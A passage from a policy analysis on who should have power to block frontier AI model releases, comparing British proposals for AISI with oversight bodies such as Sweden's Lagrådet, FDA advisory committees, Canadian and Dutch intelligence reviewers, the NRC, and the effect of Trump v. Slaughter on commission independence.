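In Britain, the question is whether to create such powers. On 13 October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, followed by AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

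Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British law. The government has no legal right to examine a model before release. Developers do not have to report incidents, produce evidence of safety before a release or allow independent verification of their claims. The committee also found too little control over training and internal use, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. It wanted better protection for whistleblowers and clearer routes to compensation.

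The remaining two gaps bear most directly on a decision to stop a model. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable, and nobody there has the power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee recommended action on both. Creating only the power would let an official stop models without a statutory test for when to do so, much as the last part of Article 93 does.

The committee's views on who should decide are less favourable to an independent commission. It wrote that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Parliament could still set the acceptable level of risk and let an independent body apply it to particular models. That would keep the choice with elected politicians while making it harder for a minister to favour or punish one company.

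A British power would also have limited reach. The committee noted that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could stop a company from selling access to British customers but not prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights on a foreign website.

### The government's answer so far

No formal government response appears to have followed, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed the subject on 30 November with the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees. Byrne (2026) provides a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham quoted a letter in which AISI warned, with much uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He set out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and AI that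 serves the public good.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles as echoing the committee's work, but they are much less specific than that work. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office describes the first principle as being able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", but does not say who would step in or under what law. It announces a cabinet committee on AI, new international standards from AISI and an offer to evaluate companies' models. It asks the companies to cooperate, but announces neither a regulator nor a power to stop a release.

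Even so, the government's position had shifted since the spring. In April the AI minister, asked about compulsory safety assessments, said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In October he told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks, and he promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents with AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). That same month, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

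The main bill before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would protect the likely targets of a cyberattack. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill may reduce the damage a dangerous model does, but it gives the government no control over the model's release.

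### Whether AISI should become a regulator

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, so it is an obvious candidate for any new power, but its supporters disagree about whether it should have one.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* proposes making AISI independent of government but keeping it technical. It would develop better tests, promote common standards and support outside assessments, without regulating anyone. One reason not to give AISI regulatory powers is that companies may be more willing to show an unreleased model to a tester that cannot punish them. The Commons committee itself credited AISI's achievements to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. Another reason is diplomatic. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China while it moves carefully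 amid calls for regulation.

But cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety, as the committee pointed out. Ritchie similarly objects, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, that AISI cannot compel companies or act when it finds a serious risk. He would have a regulator enforce the promises companies have already made to test their models and manage the risks. He also argues that one regulator for the underlying models could reduce the total burden by dealing once with some problems that would otherwise recur in many different uses.

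ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes going much further by turning AISI into an independent regulator that licenses frontier developers before, during and after a model's development. The regulator would also prohibit certain capabilities, including unauthorised self-copying and autonomous self-improvement. Developers would have to wait for permission, which reverses the default in the AI Act. Licensing would catch dangers inside a laboratory that the EU's rules may miss, but it would also give the regulator far more opportunities to delay a harmless model.

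Other politicians reject any single regulator. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, praised AISI but wanted existing regulators to apply common principles in their own fields. That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's lending model, but it is less suited to a general-purpose model whose dangers arise in every field, because no existing regulator would be responsible for deciding whether to stop it.

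The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates British regulation of AI. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth". But the committee's main examples were deepfakes, biased profiling and facial recognition, and an agency with expertise in discrimination would not necessarily know how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

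Parliament could give AISI a legal right to examine models and leave the decision to stop one to a separate body. This would give AISI more power than an adviser without rights, but less than a regulator that does everything. Because AISI would not decide whether to block a model, it would be less tempted to interpret its results to justify a decision already made. The separate body would still need enough experts to challenge a bad test, and Britain would have to recruit them from the same small group of specialists that AISI hires from.

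This division would preserve only some of the current goodwill. A company that knew AISI's findings could lead to a block would have a reason to be less candid, whichever body issued the order. But the EU's experience suggests that voluntary disclosure was already limited, since the AI Office had to follow up with formal requests after OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents.

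## What powers a commission can hold over an agency

If Parliament left AISI to test models and gave the release decision to a separate body, it would still have to choose how much power that body had. A commission's power can range from publishing its opinion of an agency's decision to making the decision in the agency's place. The table lists five designs, roughly from weakest to strongest, for a case in which an executive agency wants to block a model.

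| The commission's power | What it receives | What it produces | Who can override it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an opinion | The agency's proposed or finished decision | A public assessment | The agency, by going ahead | The agency puts up with the criticism |
| Advise before the decision | The agency's question and evidence | A vote or recommendation | The agency | The agency stops asking |
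| Approve the order before it takes effect | The order, the reasons and the file | Approval in full or in part, or refusal | A court, if the law allows an appeal | The commission sees only the agency's side |
| Hear appeals afterwards | An order in force and a complaint | The order upheld, cancelled or sent back | A higher court | The ruling comes too late, or nobody appeals |
| Make the decision | A developer's application or an agency's case for a block | A licence, conditions or a block | A court, on points of law | Delay, or a commission that nobody checks |

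### Opinions that the government may ignore

Sweden's Lagrådet, or Council on Legislation, consists of current and former judges of the country's two highest courts. The government sends it important bills before putting them to parliament. The judges examine whether a bill fits the constitution and other laws and whether it is likely to achieve its purpose. They publish their opinion, which neither the government nor parliament has to follow. The government can skip the council if the delay would do serious harm, but it must then explain why.

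The Konstitutionsutskottet, the Swedish parliament's constitutional committee, reviewed bills from four parliamentary years between 2019 and 2025 and found that the council's judges had offered comments or proposals on about half of them. *Lagrådet* (Borg 2006), a pamphlet for the free-market think tank Timbro, counts only warnings that a bill lacked adequate legal safeguards. It reports 31 such warnings in one term of a Social Democratic government, which ignored 17 of them. The figures are twenty years old and come from a political opponent of that government, but even by this count, ministers heeded 14 warnings that they could legally have ignored.

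The council has influence partly because its judges publish their view before parliament votes on the bill. Nobody votes on an agency's blocking order, so an opinion about one could have an effect only by embarrassing the agency or by influencing a court or legislature that took up the matter later.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses the Lagrådet as a precedent for an AI body that would judge companies rather than the government. The body would ask each laboratory who inside can stop a system, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer must contain a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and either a way to stop the system that somebody has used or tested or an admission that nobody has done so. Five to seven members would publish their verdict on each answer,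 with the laboratory's reply beside it. They would not test models or certify them as safe. The body would dissolve if no laboratory or investment fund took part within two years.

The same requirements would also suit government decisions to block models. The June export controls had a named official and a date, but no measurable threshold that a developer could check. Publicly reporting that omission would have been useful to Congress and other developers, but it would not have made Fable 5 available again.

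Rosenbacke and colleagues present publication as a first step that a laboratory can take alone. Later, they want each laboratory to have an internal supervisor who could halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level or letting agents operate outside a test environment. The supervisor's power would come first from a contract and eventually from a statute. Only the independent body could extend a short emergency stop. Deciding whether to extend a stop is much harder than grading written answers, and the proposed membership has one seat for AI safety research alongside others for public health, investment, law and companies that use AI. The body would need technical staff to make that decision sensibly. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

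### Advice that the agency has to ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve a drug. The committees also include patient, consumer and industry representatives, and they meet in public. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seldom goes against the votes of its advisory committees. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the agency had done by November 2022. It had gone against 36 of them, or 12 per cent. Most of the disagreements were approvals of drugs that committees had opposed. The FDA approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees opposed, and all but five of the 147 that they supported.

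A vote against a drug still tended to delay it. Among drugs that eventually reached the market, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. In that time a company could often produce better evidence, so some of the 20 approvals may not have contradicted the advice. But the FDA rarely called the committee back to review the new evidence. It approved two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, without waiting for the trial results that the advisers had wanted to see first.

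High agreement does not prove that the committees influenced the agency's decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may predict what the FDA was already going to do, or that the FDA may arrange a meeting to favour the answer it wants. The FDA has some room to do this because half of the voters between 2017 and 2021 were temporary members, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The majority vote of temporary members matched the FDA's action in 87.5 per cent of meetings and that of permanent members in 80.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures do not clearly show that the agency packs its committees.

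The greater weakness is that the agency decides whether to ask for advice. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (2026) reported 38 meetings across all FDA products in 2024 and 14 in 2025. In 2025 the agency went against three of seven committee votes on drugs, according to an analysts' count in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend in disagreement, but the fall in meetings is clear. Drug meetings resumed in 2026 after a nine-month gap, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

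In 2025 the FDA tried using "expert panels" as another source of advice. According to a paper by Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, summarised by RAPS, the panellists gave short talks, did not discuss questions from the agency, and were not screened for conflicts of interest beforehand. An official who dislikes a committee's independence can use such panels to hear from experts without giving them a vote.

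George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug evaluation, told KFF Health News for *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* that committees could do more good by settling general questions, such as which outcome a trial for a muscle disease should measure. His argument is reasonable, and an AI commission could likewise decide how to measure the help a model gives a novice, before anyone knows which company's model will fail. That would make later favouritism harder. It would not reveal whether an official had misapplied the method to a particular model, so an agency should also have to consult the commission on each decision to block a release. The statute should let the commission choose its own questions and publish its answers even if the agency never asks for them.

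### Approval before an order takes effect

In Canada, two intelligence agencies need written authorisation, usually from a minister, for certain activities that could break the law or invade Canadians' privacy. The authorisation takes effect only once the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who works part-time, approves it. He reads the minister's reasons and the material behind them, and decides whether the reasons are justified, transparent and intelligible. He does not make his own judgment about whether the operation is a good idea.

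In 2025 the commissioner approved 13 authorisations in full and one in part, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). Its yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to 58 decisions: 48 full approvals, eight partial approvals, one approval with conditions and one refusal.

Such a review lets a commissioner reject a proposal that the minister has not adequately justified, as in the partial approval in 2025. The minister wanted to let intelligence officers commit a new class of acts that would otherwise be crimes. Canadian law rules out some acts completely, including torture and detention. The minister's reasons did not explain how the new class would stay within those limits, and the commissioner held that repeating the statute's wording was not enough. He rejected that class and approved the eight others.

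Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of 12 June, which did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, would probably have failed the same test, but he could then have written better reasons and tried again. This type of review catches missing reasons more reliably than false ones. The Canadian commissioner also has no right to see Cabinet documents, even when the minister relied on them. If an official wanted to punish a developer, such documents might contain the evidence.

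The commissioner also influences the agencies less visibly, through remarks he attaches to his decisions. He made 33 in 2025. Canada's signals intelligence agency used to tell its minister that an operation "may" pick up information about Canadians. It now writes "will", following earlier remarks that applications should reflect what really happens.

The Netherlands runs a similar check on a far larger scale. The TIB, a committee of two members with judicial experience and one technical expert, rules on individual requests to hack, tap or otherwise spy after a minister has approved them. It asks whether the measure is necessary, proportionate, as targeted as possible and the least intrusive that would work. The committee judged 4,615 requests in 2025 and found 206 of them (4.5 per cent) unlawful, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag TIB 2025*. In nearly 70 per cent of those cases,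 the intelligence services submitted a revised request, often a narrower one, that the committee accepted. Sixty requests, 1.3 per cent of the total, were either found unlawful again or never resubmitted.

The committee decides about 96 per cent of requests within a week of the minister's approval. If the services cannot wait, the minister can give oral permission to start at once, which happened in 2.9 per cent of cases in 2025. The committee then reviews the operation while it is running. If the committee finds the permission unlawful, the services may have to destroy what they have collected.

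An AI statute could copy this arrangement, with an emergency block that lapses unless the commission confirms it within days. But a spy can delete a recording, whereas a commission cannot give a developer back the week its model was off the market. The people whom the Dutch and Canadian agencies watch cannot answer a request because they don't know about it. A developer would have the advantage of knowing that the agency wants to block its model, and could give the commission its own evidence.

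Both bodies are small. The TIB had 17 people and a budget of €2.15 million in 2025. The Canadian commissioner's reviews took the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff and met every statutory deadline, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2024-2025 Departmental Results Report*. A few people can check an agency's reasoning quickly, but a commission would need many more, or a third-party evaluator it could call on, to repeat a laboratory's tests on a frontier model.

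### What a low refusal rate can show

One refusal in 58 could mean that the Canadian commissioner approves whatever reaches him, or that the agencies prepare careful requests because they know he will read them.

Let *b* be the share of requests that should be refused and *d* the share of those that the commission catches. If the commission never refuses a sound request, its refusal rate is *b* × *d*. The Dutch figure of 1.3 per cent could mean that 1.3 per cent of requests were bad and the committee caught them all, or that 13 per cent were bad and it caught one in ten. A commission that catches more bad requests also gives the agency less reason to send them, so a strict commission and a lax one may report the same rate.

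Comparisons between countries are no more informative, because the bodies count different things. A Canadian authorisation can cover a whole programme of activity, whereas a Dutch request usually concerns the use of particular powers for about three months. If the Canadian commissioner ruled on every operation separately, he would make many more decisions, and his rate would probably be different.

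Refusals can also make a commission look stricter than it was. In 2025 a Dutch service asked to renew a long-running operation under a new temporary law. The Dutch committee expected to reject the request but worried about interrupting the operation, so it suggested that the service file a second request under the ordinary law. It approved the second request and rejected the first, which added a refusal to its statistics even though the operation continued. The suggestion may have been sensible, but outsiders could reasonably ask how independent a reviewer remains when it advises an agency on how to get approval.

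A low refusal rate does show that the commission rarely stopped the agency outright and, if decisions also came quickly, that prior approval did not paralyse it. The 140 or so Dutch requests that passed only after revision are better evidence of rigour than the 60 that never passed. Similarly, for laboratories, Rosenbacke and colleagues would count the decisions that changed after a challenge rather than the stops. An AI commission could publish that count, and a second body could re-examine a random sample of its approvals to estimate how many bad orders it had missed.

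A rising refusal rate may reflect worse paperwork rather than more abuse. More than a quarter of the refusals for the Dutch civilian service, and about 15 per cent of those for the military one, came from avoidable carelessness such as missing information. The committee linked this partly to the civilian service's decision to do less legal checking of its own.

### Appeals after the order

An appeal tribunal lets the agency act first. If the developer then brings a complaint, the tribunal upholds the order, cancels it or sends it back to the agency. This suits emergencies, and the tribunal spends time only on disputed orders.

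In Britain, a specialist tribunal reviews a comparable security decision, the banning of terrorist organisations. In 2006 the Home Secretary refused to lift a ban on an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran. Thirty-five MPs and peers appealed to the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission, which can examine secret evidence while security-cleared lawyers argue the appellants' side. In November 2007 it held that no reasonable minister could have believed the group still met the statutory test. The Court of Appeal refused to reopen the case, and the ban ended in June 2008.

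The tribunal succeeded partly because the statute defined what the minister had to believe, even though judges usually defer to ministers in this field. But by then the group had been banned for more than seven years, and the appeal alone had taken well over a year. A frontier model can lose most of its commercial value in less time than that, so an AI tribunal would need the power to suspend an order while it considered the case.

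An appeal also requires someone willing to bring it, and Anthropic did not sue in June. Under prior approval, the commission reviews every order whether or not the developer complains.

A legislature may also want to let the agency appeal against the commission's decisions. Since July 2024, Dutch ministers have been able to appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, over requests under the temporary law. In 2025 the TIB refused three such requests. The defence minister appealed against one refusal and won, because the committee had misunderstood what the minister had authorised. The Council of State told the committee to decide again. One case is too few to judge how often the committee errs, but it shows that a reviewer can get its facts wrong. The right of appeal has also delayed some operations, because the committee now writes much longer decisions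 in case a court reads them.

### A commission that makes the decision

At some regulators, the commissioners make the decisions themselves instead of checking a separate agency's decisions. In February 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted 4–1, with its chairman dissenting, to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first new construction it had approved since 1978. An applicant to such a commission must persuade a majority, and no single official can refuse it out of spite. But the Vogtle application had arrived almost four years before the vote, which is longer than the time between the first version of ChatGPT and Claude Mythos Preview.

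ControlAI wants a licensing regulator in Britain and has proposed one for the United States in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The US regulator would have commissioners from both parties and issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a licence to train a model above 10²⁵ operations, data centres would need one to run very large amounts of computing, and companies would need one to build an application on a licensed model. A separate expert board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

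Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes similar powers, introduced in stages. Companies would at first only notify the government of a large training run. Later they might have to submit a case that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval. The last stage is a "release gate", where a regulator authorises deployment on the basis of independent tests. If the tests were unconvincing, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model, so a first refusal would not have to be final. Belfield would also make access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on taking part in the scheme, which would give the regulator power over a developer before it had a model to release.

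Of the five designs, licensing puts the most power in one place. ControlAI's regulator would write the standards, grant the licences, enforce the prohibitions and shut models down, which comes close to the ministry that does all five jobs. Its independence would protect developers from a minister with a grudge, but not from the regulator's own mistakes or ambitions. The prohibitions would also give it wide discretion. One sets an open standard by forbidding AI that surpasses human intelligence "in general tasks". Another forbids AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems, though laboratories increasingly use AI this way already.

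ControlAI also accepts that Congress might keep the regulator inside the Commerce Department. In that case the regulator might be called a commission but still answer to the Secretary, and the proposal would differ from the FRONTIER Act's emergency power mainly in its greater reach.

### Consent from the legislature

A legislature could keep the decision for itself instead of creating a commission. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), O'Keefe (2026) proposes this for the US government's own use of AI. The plan does not cover releases by private companies.

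Congress would first list the government functions most open to abuse, perhaps including criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. It would ban AI from those functions by default, except for narrow systems and testing. To use a more general system, the president would have to send Congress a detailed description of the model, its safeguards, its test results and the people allowed to operate it. Congress could then authorise that deployment by ordinary law, and could add amendments, reporting duties or an expiry date. Officials who knowingly broke the ban could face criminal penalties.

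O'Keefe's main reason is that an obedient AI system could replace the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an unlawful order. When a few systems do the work of a department, choosing them matters as much as choosing the department's head, whom the Senate must already confirm. Congress also cannot write rules in advance for every design choice, but it can judge a finished proposal.

O'Keefe concedes much of the objection that Congress is slow, divided and short of expertise, and proposes a new congressional office with technical staff for each party and some shared staff. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also attributes weak oversight of government AI partly to legislatures' lack of access and capacity. Under O'Keefe's plan, though, deadlock in Congress is tolerable because the police go on working without the new system.

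Deadlock would be far more harmful if Congress had to approve each private release. A safe model could wait for months behind an unrelated budget dispute, and well-connected companies would lobby for early votes. If Congress had to approve each decision to block a model, deadlock would leave a dangerous model on the market. Congressional approval therefore suits a few lasting choices, such as adding a danger to the statutory list, much better than decisions about individual models.

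### Which decisions a commission should review

If a commission could review only an agency's decisions to block models, the system would favor release. Suppose the agency wrongly blocks ten safe models and wrongly clears ten dangerous ones, and the commission corrects half of the mistakes it reviews. Five safe models would remain blocked, while all ten dangerous models would remain cleared. The agency would also learn that clearing a model brings no scrutiny.

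A regulator can fail by holding back, as the Swiss banking supervisor FINMA did with Credit Suisse. FINMA had broad powers and had worried about the bank for years before its collapse in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it used many of those powers but never the most drastic one. They propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act and let others review them. For AI, a third-party evaluator who reported a serious danger could be entitled to a written answer from the agency within a fixed time. If the answer was unreasonable, the commission could send it back.

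It is harder to say whether the commission should then be able to order a block itself, since it would be substituting its judgement for the agency's with less technical support. For a hosted model, sending the matter back is probably enough, because the agency can still act later. When a developer is about to publish weights, the agency may not get another chance to act, so a power to order a short hold would be worth its risks.

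Limited releases also need review, because the customers that officials approve have no motive to complain and those they exclude may not know the criteria. The government allowed only selected customers to use Mythos 5, and it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. A commission could require the agency to state its criteria. It could then compare them with the list of customers and hear from a hospital or software company that thinks it meets them. The commission would not need to choose the customers itself.

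A request from an official should count as a decision too, even if it has no legal force. Otherwise the agency could avoid the commission by asking instead of ordering. The statute could require officials to put these requests in writing and send the commission a copy, and could make a request lapse if the commission doesn't approve it within a few days. A developer could still choose to hold its model back, but it would know that the request no longer stood.

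Claude Mythos Preview was a different case because Anthropic itself chose to withhold it. The public has an interest in that choice, since companies that were not Anthropic's partners could not use the model to find flaws in their own software. But it would be reckless to let a commission order the release of a model that its developer considers dangerous. The developer usually knows the most about the risks, and publishing the weights could never be undone. The weakest design fits this case best. A commission could examine the company's evidence in confidence and publish an opinion on whether the danger justified the restriction and whether the company chose its partners fairly.

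Withholding would be hardest to detect if the government kept a capable model from the public while using it itself, because officials would have an obvious reason to classify the whole arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials classify a record's contents but never its existence, so the public would at least learn that officials had decided to withhold a model. O'Keefe's rule would require officials to ask Congress before using the model for criminal investigations or domestic surveillance.

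## Who appoints, removes and pays the commissioners

A commission can reliably overrule an agency only if the government cannot dismiss the commissioners for doing so. But ministers then give up control over decisions for which voters may still blame them.

### Why a government would give up control

A government can gain by making its own promises hard to break. Suppose ministers sincerely promise to block AI models only on safety grounds. A year later, a developer criticises them just before an election, and they are tempted to find an excuse to delay its next model. Developers can foresee this, so they give the promise little weight from the start and may launch elsewhere. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. If ministers hand the decision to people who don't face an election, the promise becomes a credible commitment. The same reasoning applies to a promise to stop dangerous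 models, which ministers may regret when such a model belongs to a national champion.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied this argument to regulators in Europe. Majone (1998) described independent regulators as operating outside the hierarchical control of government departments. Majone (2000) warned that the European Commission was becoming too political to make credible commitments, and proposed delegating more of its work to independent agencies. The same concern would now apply to the Commission's power to recall AI models. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, observes that delegating to independent agencies reverses the usual practice of choosing an agent who shares one's goals. A minister who appoints allies to a commission keeps control of it without gaining credibility.

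The main objection is democratic, because voters cannot remove a commissioner who makes a bad decision, as they can a president. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that with one president in charge, nobody doubts whom to blame, whereas a group of equals, in Alexander Hamilton's words, "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Justice Neil Gorsuch added that even experts' policy decisions almost always involve trade-offs between competing values. One such trade-off, which expertise in machine learning does not settle, is whether the public should bear a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe so that companies can repair their software sooner.

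The objection is much weaker if the legislature sets the acceptable level of risk and the commission only applies it, as Parliament could do in Britain. Even then, an AI commission would be harder to hold to account than a central bank, because people can compare inflation with the bank's target but cannot easily observe a catastrophe that the commission prevented.

### The parts of an independent commission

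Several members are harder to pressure than one director, and staggered terms stop one president from choosing them all. If terms last *T* years and expire at even intervals, a president serving four years fills 4/*T* of the seats. The Federal Reserve Board, which governs the US central bank, has seven members with 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), so a president normally fills two seats. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with five-year terms, so a president fills four. Commissioners' terms must last longer than eight years to keep a president from filling a majority of seats in one four-year term. Ten-year terms would be long enough for an AI commission, but a member's technical knowledge could be badly out of date by the end.

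By law, no more than three of the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may belong to one party, as Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) notes. A president can comply with such a cap and still have a one-party commission by dismissing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty. In March 2025 President Trump left only Republicans on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition and protects consumers, by dismissing its last two Democrats.

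A quorum is the number of members who must take part before a commission can act. The nuclear commission needs three, according to Utility Dive. This requirement prevents one or two members from deciding alone, but it also lets a president disable the commission by removing members, or the Senate by refusing to confirm new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could also require a supermajority. If a decision needed four votes out of five, the president's three appointees would have to persuade a member of the other party. That would make a partisan decision to block a model's release less likely, but it would also make an urgent and justified one harder.

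A government that cannot dismiss commissioners may still be able to weaken them by cutting their funding. At a hearing in May 2026, a senator criticised a proposal to cut the budget of the nuclear commission's inspector general by nearly a quarter (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2026). Congress can avoid yearly bargaining by providing a permanent source of money, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024. Fees from developers would also work if the statute set them by a formula, because a commission that had to negotiate its income with three or four companies would depend on them instead of on the government.

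The commission needs security clearances as well as its own scientists and lawyers, and clearances are harder to protect. A commissioner without one could not read the government's classified cyber tests, which may be part of the evidence for blocking a release. American judges have largely left clearance decisions to the executive branch since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. A statute could bar the agency from relying on evidence it does not show the commission, so that withholding a clearance would weaken the agency's own case.

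All these arrangements have traditionally depended on removal protection, a rule that a president may dismiss a commissioner only for stated causes. The usual American wording is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which does not cover disagreement over a decision.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Trump told the two FTC Democrats that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of any of those faults. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, the day before the Commerce Department lifted its last controls on Fable 5, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. It held that the FTC's removal protection violated the separation of powers, and it overruled what remained of Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 decision that had upheld the protection.

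The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings and sues in federal court, and the Court classed all three powers as executive. The ruling directly covered only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. He could almost certainly do the same to members of an AI commission that licensed models or issued blocking orders.

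The Federal Reserve is the only confirmed exception. In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court upheld its governors' protection against removal without cause. It also held that Trump had to give one of them, Lisa Cook, notice and a hearing before dismissing her. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the First Congress's creation of a national bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. The exception is unlikely to help an AI commission, because it has no counterpart from the 1790s.

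The law is less settled for bodies that only decide disputes. The Court left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialist courts from removal, such as those of the Tax Court, which hears taxpayers' disputes with the government. Yet it classed the FTC's in-house hearings as executive, and the dissenters asked how those hearings differ from the Tax Court's. One possible answer is that the FTC, unlike the Tax Court, brings the cases it judges. If judges accept that distinction, a tribunal hearing developers' appeals against the Commerce Department might keep its protection. A commission that had to approve each order before it took effect would have a weaker claim to protection, because it would take part in making the order.

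The Court also noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely assist Congress. A body that examined blocking orders and published opinions about them might therefore fall outside the rule, so Congress is most likely to be able to protect the commissioners with the least power.

Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that the president now controls commissions that Congress may have given such broad powers only because it expected them to be independent of him. He described a business out of favour with the White House that escapes one agency's investigation, only to face a hostile rule or prosecution from another. A statute could prevent the president from using an AI commission this way by providing that its power to block models lapses if a court strikes down its members' protection from removal. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves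 the Fed’s Independence* points out that the Court did not decide whether the FTC's powers can survive without that protection.

### A privacy board without a quorum

A pending case may show whether a body that mainly investigates and advises can keep its independence. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews and reports on US counterterrorism programmes but cannot stop them. It has five seats with six-year terms. In early 2025 Trump dismissed two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair was already leaving, so only one member, a Republican, remained. According to The Record, the board could no longer open or close projects, although its staff could continue work it had already approved.

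A district judge ruled the dismissals unlawful in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) suspended that ruling on 1 July. It later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided Slaughter (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The case still appeared to be open in mid-November 2026, when James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the court to side with the board. The board's statute lists no grounds for dismissal, so the judges could rule for Trump without deciding whether Congress may protect such a body.

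Members of Congress warned in a court brief, publicised by Senator Wyden's office (2025), that a president who can dismiss a board's members at will can keep dismissing them until the board lacks a quorum. An AI statute could make that tactic less useful by requiring the agency to get a federal judge's approval for any blocking order if the commission lost its quorum. A president who emptied the commission to escape review would then face a judge he could not dismiss, and the government could still stop a dangerous model. The same fallback would work if a court struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal.

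### The nuclear commission under White House direction

A president can also gain control of a commission without replacing most of its members or changing its formal powers. Congress created the NRC in 1975 to keep safety regulation apart from the promotion of nuclear power, which became the Energy Department's job. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), the president decides if the NRC and the White House cannot agree on a rule.

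That June, the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, by email on a Friday evening. Nobody had fired a nuclear commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

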